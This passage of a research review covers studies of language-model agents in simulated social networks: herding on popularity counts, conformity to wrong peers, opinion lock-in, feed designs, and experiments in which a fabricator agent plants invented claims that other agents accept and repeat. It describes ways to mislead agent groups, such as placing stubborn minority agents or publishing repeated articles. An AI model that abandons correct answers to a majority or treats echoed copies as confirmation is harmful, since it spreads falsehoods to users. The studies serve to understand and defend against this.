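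The agents' cascades did not reliably correct themselves within 720 turns, though they might have done so later. A change near zero means different things for different models. GPT-5 had little to correct because it stayed close to its independent judgement throughout, while Gemma 3 4B had a great deal to correct.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The human and agent tasks differed. People listened to songs and could stop whenever they liked, and half of them heard no more than one, whereas agents read lyrics and had to choose four. People downloaded songs they wanted to keep, but agents gave up nothing by recommending one. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a study in which people do exactly what the agents did.

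The measure of divergence may also exaggerate the gap. Agents had more uneven tastes than people in the independent world, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19. Divergence depends on the ratio between a song's new share and its old one. A song that rises to 10% from 2% adds 0.16 to the sum, but one that rises to 10% from 0.5% adds 0.30. Agents left more songs with very small shares, so a similar shift in popularity could produce a larger score. This can't explain why reasoning models diverged less than others, because their independent tastes were the most uneven.

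When the titles were in random order, most models picked about equally often from every part of the list, while people strongly favoured the top. So when the list was sorted by count, people were partly responding to position, and they may follow the counts themselves less than the sorted results suggest. Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, reacted far more to news near the top of the feed. Those agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, one of only two models that showed any preference for early titles in the song task, and that preference was modest. Sensitivity to position seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

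The agents with and without counts had the same songs and instructions, so the findings within the agent experiment don't depend on any of these comparisons. However, they may not hold outside worlds made up of copies of a single model, as every world in the experiment was. Copies of one model share many tastes and a susceptibility to counts, and personas may add little real disagreement. A mixed population might include enough agents that ignore the counts to start a correction.

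Hashemi and colleagues showed that popularity counts pulled agents away from their own judgement. They could not show that this made the agents less accurate, because a song recommendation is neither true nor false. If agents judge a claim badly on their own, moving away from that judgement could even make them more accurate.

### A simulated feed with visible counts

Agents on a social network usually see posts as well as counts, and don't have to engage with any of them. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated the Chinese social network Weibo in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* They gave 558 agents profiles and connections taken from real users, started the network with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek, and ran it for a simulated day. On each turn, an agent saw a set of posts with their like and reshare counts, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

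Peng and colleagues varied the number of posts in a feed (about 7, 10, 18 or 33) and what the prompt described as normal. One version of the prompt included no norm, another described about 80% of reactions as likes, and a third described about 90% of redistribution as reposting. No version included an instruction to follow popular posts.

In every condition, posts with more earlier reactions were more likely to get another, but the strength of this link varied a great deal. The table shows how much the log-odds of a reaction rose for each unit of popularity on a logarithmic scale, calculated by adding up Peng and colleagues' published coefficients.

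| Posts shown | Nothing said about norms | Liking described as normal | Reposting described as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 33 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

With longer feeds, agents followed popularity somewhat less closely under the first two prompts and much more closely under the third. Agents that received the repost prompt and 33 posts did nothing but read in 98% of cases. In the fitted model, their chance of reacting to a post was 0.8% at a popularity of 0 and 96% at a popularity of 1, compared with 3.7% and 87% for agents that received 7 posts. The agents with long feeds were more selective, and their selections were closely tied to popularity.

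This is weaker evidence of herding than the song experiment provides. Peng and colleagues did not assign the counts at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did with their false upvotes, and they had no condition without counts. An interesting post would attract reactions early and keep attracting them even if agents ignored the counts. They also used a single small model, Qwen-8B.

In the simulation's longer feeds, the link between popularity and reactions was twice as strong when the agents' context included one sentence about what other users normally do. If this holds elsewhere, a platform that edits its agents' instructions, as Moltbook does through the heartbeat file, could make them follow popularity more or less closely without changing the models or the ranking.

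### When the crowd is right or wrong

Measuring whether herding makes agents less accurate requires questions with known answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then saw six invented peers' answers, without reasons, and answered again. Either all six peers were right, all six gave the same wrong answer, or three were right and three gave different wrong answers.

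| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

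Models abandoned right answers 47 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers gave mixed answers. They corrected wrong answers only 19 points more often when their peers were unanimously right than when answers were mixed. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The mixed group exaggerates this difference because it already helped models to be right. Half of its members gave the right answer, and no wrong answer had more than one supporter. This left less room for unanimous support to improve accuracy and more room for unanimous error to reduce it. Without the mixed group as a baseline, the rates are 63% misled and 52% corrected. Three of the four models were still easier to mislead than to correct, but Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong.

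Differences in question difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap. A model can be misled only on questions it first got right and corrected only on those it first got wrong, which were probably harder. Models also changed many answers without pressure. When all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral and Llama changed their answers about 44% of the time.

Gemma switched from only 18% of its right answers when the group unanimously gave a wrong one. Under Van de Rijt's condition, a false majority on such questions should therefore shrink among Gemma agents, as it did among Asch's subjects. Qwen switched from 96%, so a false majority could sustain itself among Qwen agents. Checking this would require testing Qwen with groups in which 60%, 70% or 80% of peers support the same wrong answer.

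AI agents can conform even on easy questions. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted visual tests like Asch's for models that can process images. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models were right every time when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that others had. They conformed more when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

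Qu and colleagues also found an effect of status. When one peer in a mixed group was called a "team leader" or similar, models abandoned 20.6% of right answers, up from 15.6%. When the number of peers with such titles rose from one to five, models moved about 30 points towards those peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so the number of peers supporting the titled peers' answer also rose from one to five. Much of the increase may have come from this added support rather than the titles.

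When the group was unanimously wrong, asking the models to reason step by step reduced the share of right answers they abandoned from 64% to 37%. It also made them less likely to accept a correct answer from their peers. A separate instruction to reconsider had the same drawback, because models mostly returned to their first answer. The reasoning models' resistance to popularity counts in the song experiment may therefore have a drawback that a test with songs can't detect, since an agent that pays less attention to others is harder to mislead but may also miss a sound correction.

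### Groups that settle on what they would not choose

Qu and colleagues tested one agent at a time against invented peers. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let groups of agents interact, usually 50 at a time. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. On each turn, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and had to say which opinion it wanted to support. It did not see its own previous answer.

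They describe the balance of opinion as $m$, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose the first option followed the same curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority and $h$ is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours the first option. Combined with van de Rijt's condition, the curve shows when a group can become stuck on the option it does not prefer. The pull must be above 1 and the leaning must be weaker than

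$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 2, this limit is about 0.27. Suppose that agents lean towards option A, but 90% of the group supports B.

| Leaning towards A ($h$) | Chance of choosing B, group evenly split | Chance of choosing B, 90% support B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 83% |

With the weaker leaning toward A, support for B grows from 90% to 94% and keeps growing, even though agents in an evenly divided group would mostly choose A. With the stronger leaning, support for B drops from 90% to 83% and keeps falling until A wins.

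In simulations, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90% began with the second, nearly all groups stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model moved to renewable energy whatever the starting split. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

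The researchers call this misalignment, meaning a departure from what the group would have chosen from an even start. One pair was cats and dogs, and most of the others were political choices without a correct answer. The agents saw only the names of the two options and the list of supporters. An agent with an article or some evidence might have a stronger leaning. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, add that such effects can change in unexpected ways as groups grow, so results from 50 agents may not hold for 50,000.

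De Marzo and colleagues also report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in higher-scoring models. The difference may come from the tasks. A better model may identify the majority more consistently when a list of supporters is almost the only information it has, but lyrics give it something else to base its choice on. De Marzo and colleagues also turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it.

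A temporary minority can push a group across the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, waited for the group to shift, and then removed them. In the gender example, 35 of these agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 ordinary ones. In some other cases, fewer than one for every ten ordinary agents was enough. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can have the same effect by posting more often or being promoted more by an algorithm, since agents respond to the support they see. Faked votes like those on early Moltbook could also shift a group, even if the site later removed them.

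## A simulated platform built on reposts: whether other feeds do better

Agents in the song experiment chose from a fixed list. On a social network, a repost can also lead an agent to follow the author, which changes what the agent sees from then on. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated such a platform with 500 agents that could post, repost and follow each other. They then tested whether six changes, either to the feed or to what agents could see about each other, would spread attention more evenly and reduce the influence of strongly partisan users.

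The agents stand in for American voters. Each has a persona based on one person's answers to the American National Election Studies, a survey that covers age, income, religion, party and political views. A language model then added an occupation and hobbies. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns when they repeated the unaltered version with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

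An earlier simulation gave some reason to expect a better feed to help. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested a feed that highlighted posts liked by people with opposing politics. This feed led to more constructive and less toxic conversation across party lines than the other two feeds tested.

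### One round

At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks an agent at random and gives it a feed of ten posts. Five come from accounts the agent follows. The other five come from accounts it doesn't follow, and posts with many reposts are more likely to appear there. The agent can repost something from the feed, or pick one of ten news headlines and post it with a comment.

After an agent reposts something, it sees the author's short biography and follower count and decides whether to follow the author. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), a later paper that used the same simulator, reports this detail.

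Suppose agent A reposts B's comment on a story about hospital bills. The comment now has one more repost, so strangers are more likely to see it, and A's followers may see it too. If A also follows B, B's later posts will compete for the five places in A's feed reserved for followed accounts. A repost can therefore bring B attention long after the comment has disappeared from view.

### Who got the attention

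In the unaltered version, 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. The Gini coefficient was 0.94 for reposts and 0.83 for followers. The most popular account had about 203 followers on average, while the average account had 7.

Some inequality would arise by chance, because there were only about 1.1 reposts per post. If the reposts had been spread at random, a third of posts would have had none and the Gini coefficient would have been about 0.50. Reposts in the simulation were far more unequal than that. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the gap to preferential attachment, in which attention attracts more attention. The feed makes this likely because half of its posts are already popular.

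Agents also mostly followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index,

$$\text{E–I} = \frac{\text{ties between parties} - \text{ties within parties}}{\text{all ties}},$$

which averaged −0.84. About 8% of ties therefore crossed party lines.

Strong partisans gained only slightly more followers and reposts than moderates. Across five runs, the correlation between an agent's partisanship and its number of followers averaged 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. The correlation with reposts averaged 0.09. In one run the two correlations were only 0.01 and 0.03, but the other four gave 0.12 to 0.14 for followers and 0.07 to 0.12 for reposts, so the simulation probably does favour partisans a little.

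Larooij and Törnberg see this as a sign that polarised users and content attract disproportionate attention, but their measure covers only the users. Michailidis and colleagues define it as the difference between the scores that the survey respondent gave the two parties on a 100-point scale of warmth, divided by 100. Someone who gave one party 95 and the other 5 scores 0.9. An agent with that persona can still post a dull headline with a sober comment, so the correlation is very weak evidence that reposts favour sensational content. It is no evidence about false content, because nobody checked whether the posts were true.

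### Six alternatives

Larooij and Törnberg made four changes to the feed and two to what agents could see about each other. The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

| Version | Most followers of one account | Most reposts of one post | Agents' decisions to follow, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 203 | 243 | 73.6% |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | 69.5% |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | 121 | 74.2% |
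| Other party's posts favoured | 188 | 181 | 77.1% |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts favoured | 168 | 180 | 64.3% |
| Popularity counts hidden | 190 | 169 | 81.5% |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | 68.5% |

They describe the changes as more extreme than a real platform would accept, so that the results show the most each could achieve. However, each change affected only the five posts from strangers, and changing all ten posts in the feed might have done more.

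The chronological version, which showed the newest posts first, reduced inequality most. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts and from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers. Larooij and Törnberg explain that a post's popularity no longer put it in strangers' feeds, which broke the loop between visibility and reposts. Agents still followed their own party as much as before.

The link between partisanship and influence became stronger under the chronological feed. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background, but they did not test this. More simply, the feed may have reduced the variation in follower numbers, making a small existing advantage easier to detect without increasing it. Suppose an agent one standard deviation more partisan than average gains two extra followers. If follower numbers have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation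 is 0.10. If the most popular accounts shrink and the standard deviation falls to 8, the correlation rises to 0.25, although partisans still gain only two followers.

One version of the feed reversed the popularity rule, so that posts with few reposts were more likely to appear. It also made attention more equal, though less so than chronological order did. The link with partisanship and the preference for one's own party did not measurably change. A rule based on repost numbers does not depend on who wrote a post or what it says, so there is little reason to expect it to affect either result.

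Showing agents more posts from political opponents, especially the most distant ones, had little effect on any measure. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that exposure is not enough, because agents kept engaging with posts they already agreed with.

**Empathetic and reasoned posts favoured.** Perspective, the program that scored toxicity in the Chirper.ai study, can also score text for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. Only the feed that favoured posts with high scores substantially weakened the link between partisanship and engagement. The E–I index rose to −0.74, meaning about 13% of ties crossed party lines, but one of the five unaltered runs reached the same value.

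This feed also made attention slightly more unequal. Larooij and Törnberg explain that a narrow set of high-scoring posts received most of the visibility. But the most popular post had fewer reposts than in the unaltered version, so the attention probably went to a small group of posts rather than one or two.

This version comes closest to explicit review, because a program scores each post's text regardless of how many agents have reposted it. But the score reflects how the post is written, so a polite, carefully argued falsehood could rate well.

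Hiding repost and follower counts barely affected inequality, party ties or the advantage of partisans. But agents reposted more often, in 58.6% of steps instead of 52.5%, and agreed to follow more authors. When explaining their choices, agents often used follower counts to judge an author's influence. Larooij and Törnberg infer that agents were less selective about status without the counts.

In the song experiment, where every agent saw all 48 titles, visible counts alone were enough to cause herding. On this platform, popular posts filled half of each feed whether or not the counts were visible, and agents could not repost what they never saw. Which posts appeared in the feed therefore seems to have mattered more than the counts beside them.

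Hiding authors' biographies did little to make agents follow more opponents, even though biographies can reveal an author's politics. Agents decide whether to follow someone just after choosing to repost that person's post, which may already have shown them which side the author is on.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Larooij and Törnberg argue from these results that the problems come more from the basic design of social media than from ranking. Agents repost what provokes or pleases them, reposts lead to follows, and follows determine what agents see next. They argue that better feeds can't do much about this as long as partisan reactions build the network.

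The paper states that the problems appear even without recommendation algorithms. But half of the unaltered feed favours posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a better test because it removes that rule. Party segregation and the small advantage of partisans remained in that version, which supports the paper's argument. However, about half of the inequality in both reposts and followers beyond what chance would produce disappeared, so ranking caused much of it.

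None of the six versions separated following from reposting. A platform where agents follow accounts without having reposted them first, or one with no reposts at all, would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

### News posts and position in the feed

Li and colleagues, whose agents reacted far more to news near the top of the feed, compared ways to increase engagement with reliable news. They did not study inequality or partisanship. They randomly assigned their agents to five kinds of feed and used posts from 35 outlets rated high for quality and low for bias. The table shows how often agents liked, reposted or commented on news, or followed a news account.

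| Feed of 40 posts | Reactions to news per feed | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| The same two posts, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

The large effect of position is weak evidence of what agents thought of the news. In the unaltered feed, 70% of all reactions went to the first three posts. If those three posts shared the reactions equally, any two of them would get about 47% of the total, whatever they contained. Li and colleagues also report that a post in first place got the same engagement whether or not it was news.

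The unaltered feed ran from newest to oldest, so a chronological feed favors the most recent post for agents like these. On a busy platform, each post would get a short turn at the top, which may be another reason chronological order spread attention in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini.

The celebrity version shows that an agent's repost can depend on the apparent author. The posts had the same text and average position as in the version with two news posts at random places. The only changes were the displayed name and a label marking the account as verified. Li and colleagues estimate that reposts were about 2.7 times as common under a celebrity's name and follows five times as common, while likes rose by only 7%. If reposts measured approval of the content, the name should have made no difference.

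To check the simulation against people, Li and colleagues used an experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. They divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. The ratio was 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two extra posts and 1.11 for agents with four.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because all three results are close to 1, the score that agents would get by choosing posts at random. If news's share of the feed rose by five percentage points, its share of those agents' reactions would also rise by five points. The studies also measured different things, since people watched videos and agents reacted to posts. Li and colleagues had no comparable human experiment for position or celebrity names, and they advise caution about the size of the position effect.

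Each feed in this study was also a fresh random sample, so one agent's reactions never changed what another agent saw. The results show what agents react to, but not what would rise over time if those reactions determined the feed.

### Personas that exaggerate

Larooij and Törnberg themselves warn in a review of such simulations, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), that language models revive old concerns about whether simulated societies match real ones. One reason for doubt is how researchers turn survey responses into personas.

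The survey asks people how warmly they feel towards politicians and groups. In the simulator, an answer of 90 or more becomes a statement such as "You love Joe Biden", and an answer of 10 or less becomes one such as "You hate Donald Trump". A respondent with strong feelings about a politician may rarely think about politics, but the agent receives the statement with every decision it makes.

Michailidis and colleagues tested how much these statements matter. They first removed the loves and hates, then the party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and finally the vote in the 2020 election. The agents kept their other characteristics, including a general political leaning such as "slightly liberal" and the problems they considered most important. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps.

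Before the simulation began, agents answered a questionnaire. With full personas, they showed a gap in warmth between their own party and the other that was 15 points larger than the real respondents' gap. Every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the loves and hates from the personas reduced the gap in warmth to the human level, but agents' views of their opponents' character became milder only when their party was removed too.

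The same changes also made the network more mixed. With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. Removing only the loves and hates didn't change this, but removing the party as well produced the largest shift towards a mixed network. With all three kinds of statement removed, the share of ties between parties came close to the 21.5% that another study had found among American state legislators on Twitter. Four different language models gave consistent results.

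This affects several of the original findings. The extreme preference for one's own party depends heavily on a few sentences in the persona. The link between partisanship and reposts also weakened as those sentences were removed. That link was partly built in, because the same survey answers determine both an agent's partisanship score and the parties it is told to love or hate.

The feed that favoured the other party may also have failed because of the agents' personas. Michailidis and colleagues used that feed for their main results, and agents did follow opponents once the personas contained fewer partisan statements. Larooij and Törnberg may therefore have found only that exposure does not help agents instructed to hate the other side, which is a much narrower result than a limit on all social media.

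Removing partisan statements from public biographies had little effect, which matches the earlier result for hidden biographies. Michailidis and colleagues did not test whether personas affect how unequally attention is distributed.

They also warn against choosing whichever persona gives the most realistic network, because no version matched all their human benchmarks. When Democratic agents followed opponents about as often as the legislators did, the gap in warmth had already fallen below the survey level. Adding a non-political statement ("You love soccer" or "You hate soccer") did not reduce political division.

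On Moltbook, a platform whose members really are agents, owners write persona files for their agents. If a few sentences can determine whose posts an agent reposts, these files could divide the platform into camps even if the models themselves had no strong political preferences.

### Limits on actions, and other arbitrary settings

Researchers also have to decide how often agents act and what they can do. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such decisions affect a comparison of feeds. The researchers gave agents ten posts at a time, either in chronological order or from one of two recommendation systems, and counted how many actions each agent took.

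With a limit of 12 actions per turn, the feeds made no meaningful difference, because agents came close to the limit with all of them. After Sarangi and colleagues raised the limit to 20, agents took an average of 16.9 actions with one recommendation system and 15.6 with the chronological feed. Both figures are implausible for someone looking at ten posts, so the researchers changed the prompts to encourage more realistic behaviour. The strictest version reduced activity to about two actions. The differences between the feeds then shrank or disappeared, though they held up better with a larger model from the same family.

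A similar limit affects Larooij and Törnberg's finding that chronological order did little to change the rates of posting and reposting. Each step allowed a single action, and in the unaltered version agents reposted in 52.5% of steps and posted in 47.4%, so they almost never did nothing. The simulation could not have shown whether a dull feed would lead people to leave.

The high rate of reposting also seems to depend on the set-up. In the Weibo simulation by Peng and colleagues, agents could read or like a post without reposting it. They reposted in fewer than 0.2% of cases when the prompt described no norm, and in at most 5.5% when it described reposting as normal. The model and language also differed, but if agents repost this rarely when they have other options, a network that grows through reposts would grow much more slowly.

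Sarangi and colleagues also rebuilt another team's simulation of echo chambers, groups in which connected agents hold similar opinions. With GPT-4o-mini, neighbours' opinions became alike, and an index of the correlation between them reached 0.41. When the researchers used the small Qwen3.5-4B instead, the index was −0.11 and the pattern disappeared. Larooij and Törnberg checked their unaltered version with other models, but their main results for the six alternatives come from GPT-4o-mini alone.

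Wording that looks equivalent to a researcher can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent's persona told it to be strategic and maximise its own score. Changing the persona from a paragraph to a bulleted list with the same meaning lowered the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a check on DeepSeek alone would have suggested that the format didn't matter.

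Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Increasing the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how much agents remembered or how often they were active had no significant effect. Larooij and Törnberg used ten posts throughout, so feed size may have contributed to the party segregation they found, but an effect this small could explain very little of it.

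Ye and colleagues propose that researchers test stronger claims more thoroughly. A simulation meant to suggest ideas needs only modest checks, an explanation of why something happens needs more, and advice on what platforms should do needs the most. By that standard, the ranking of the six alternatives is still a set of ideas to test. The finding that popularity in the feed concentrates reposts has firmer support, because it follows from the feed's rule for selecting posts, and the chronological version changed only that rule. But Ye and colleagues, Sarangi and colleagues, and Michailidis and colleagues did not test how the concentration changes with other prompts, personas or feed lengths.

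## False claims in agent networks: whether repetition passes for confirmation

Some researchers have planted false claims among agents and tracked what happened to the claims. An agent may accept a false claim, pass it on, or pass on false claims more often than true ones. Only the last would mean that a network selects for falsehood, because an agent that believes and repeats everything it reads will spread many errors without favouring them.

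### A shared web of articles

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed of these experiments in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They compare their results to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

Each trial has six agents. One, the fabricator, is told to argue for an invented claim, while the other five are not told to favour it. The agents exchange short messages with their neighbours, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. At first this web contains only real background pages, none of which mentions the invented person, product or event. The fabricator then publishes an article about the invented subject.

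In each of the ten rounds that follow, an agent searches for the claim, reads the top three results and its neighbours' messages, and accepts the claim, rejects it or remains uncertain. It then rewrites its notes. If it accepted the claim, it also publishes a supporting article that the others can find in the next round.

Publishing an article here works like a repost, except that the search engine ranks pages by how well their words match the claim, not by engagement. Repetition matters because it fills the three search results. The fabricator publishes in every round, so it can fill all three alone by the third round. Agents see only titles and excerpts, so they can't tell that two articles have the same author.

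Yu and colleagues wrote 540 claims, ranging from the ordinary (a pop group has a new member) to the impossible (there is a largest prime number). The table shows the percentage of the five agents that accepted a claim after ten rounds in which every agent could message every other. The last column comes from a sample of 100 claims.

| Model of the five agents | Asked alone, with nothing to read | Fabricator uses the same model | Fabricator uses Qwen3-8B |
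|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 17.6 |

All the models accepted far more claims after reading about them. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47% when the fabricator was also Opus 5, but only 10% when it was the small Qwen3-8B. Stronger models probably write more convincing articles, so the third column depends on the fabricator's skill as well as the readers' caution.

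Four Qwen models accepted 98% of the most plausible claims and 82% of the impossible ones. The wording may have inflated the second figure. One claim, for instance, describes a 2024 paper that identified the largest prime number. An agent could accept that such a paper exists without believing its mathematics.

False beliefs also affected the agents' later advice. When the researchers asked agents to recommend three items from the relevant category, such as wristbands, Qwen3-32B agents included the nonexistent item in 76% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 16%.

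### Agreement among agents that read the same pages

Yu and colleagues also arranged the agents in a tree and in two communities. For most models this changed acceptance by only a few percentage points, which is unsurprising because every agent searched the same web. But Opus 5's acceptance fell from 47% in the fully connected network to 34% in the two communities.

How the agents were connected had more effect on how quickly they accepted claims. For each claim, the researchers recorded the last round in which any agent switched to accepting it, leaving out the first round. Among Qwen models, that round averaged 3.7 in the two communities and 5.1 in the fully connected network. The researchers suggest that conflicting messages delay acceptance when agents have more neighbours. But because only the last switch counts, a group whose agents wavered would also look slow, even if most had accepted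 the claim early.

The five agents usually ended up agreeing. In the fully connected network, all five Sonnet 5 agents accepted the same 32.5% of claims, which accounts for nearly all of their 34.0% average acceptance rate. Agents can agree without persuading each other. When Qwen3-8B agents could only search, with no messages or notes, they accepted 85.0% of claims and were unanimous on 84.8%. Copies of one model that read the same three results tend to reach the same verdict, so agreement among five agents may be little better evidence than one agent's verdict.

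*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool. Adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers.

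### How one source became two

In one trial with Claude Sonnet 5, the fabricator claimed that Amazon had an internal division called Project Bindweed, set up around 2022 to bring together its research on delivery drones. The fabricator's article supported this with a real figure, Amazon's $61.1 billion of capital spending that year.

In the next round, an honest agent found the article and two background pages. The agent remained uncertain because "only one source specifically mentions Project Bindweed", and saved this objection in its notes.

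One round later, the agent's search returned a second article about the division. Either the fabricator or an agent that believed the first article had written it. Either way, the information came from the fabricator, since no page had mentioned the project before. Two neighbours had also pointed out that the claim had only one source. The agent accepted the claim anyway, explaining, "Two independent sources now explicitly confirm Project Bindweed exists since 2022". It then published a third article, in which it wrote that the evidence had grown substantially. The agent could not see who had written the first two articles, but their excerpts began with the same sentence, which could have made it suspicious.

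In a similar trial with GPT-5.5, the fabricator published an article about a Xiaomi wristband that does not exist. Two honest agents accepted the claim and published their own articles. Another agent, which had been waiting for independent evidence, found all three articles and accepted the claim too.

The second article about Project Bindweed should have changed almost nothing. Each new article should change the odds that a claim is true as follows:

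$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{new article} \mid \text{claim true, earlier articles})}{P(\text{new article} \mid \text{claim false, earlier articles})}$$

Suppose an agent starts by giving the division a 10% chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 9, and an independent article is four times as likely to appear if the division exists as if it doesn't. One article raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. A second independent article raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. But an agent that repeats the first article will do so whether or not the division exists, so its article leaves the odds unchanged.

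| Articles found | Chance that the claim is true, if all are independent | The same, if the later ones repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |

Counting the articles would therefore make the agent almost three times as confident as it should be. An article repeating the claim would add some evidence if its author had checked the claim first, but the agents in this experiment had nothing outside the simulated web to check it against.

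### Copies in the news

The same problem arises with ordinary news, because outlets often reprint each other's stories. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The paper then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation, using 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows the percentage of these claims that each model accepted.

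| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical, with a note that they have one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three in different words, with a similar note | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

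The two small models, Llama and phi4, were much more likely to believe a claim when three outlets carried the same text, but ten copies persuaded them less often than three. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually believed a single report, so repetition could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected identical reports when a note identified them as coming from one source, but agents on a social network would rarely get such a note.

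Instructions alone may not fully offset the effect of repetition on models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that telling models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the influence of repeated sources, but mostly did not restore the models' original preferences between sources.

Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies before a model saw them. In a test with real articles into which they had inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the copied lies. When the researchers kept only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9%. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

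Agents usually write new text instead of copying, so their repetition is harder to detect. The researchers' similarity test missed every article that a language model had reworded. A second test, checking whether a later report contained new names, caught most of these rewrites but recognised only 17% of ordinary news articles that drew on the same source. Neither test solves the problem of sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other.

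### After the fabricator leaves

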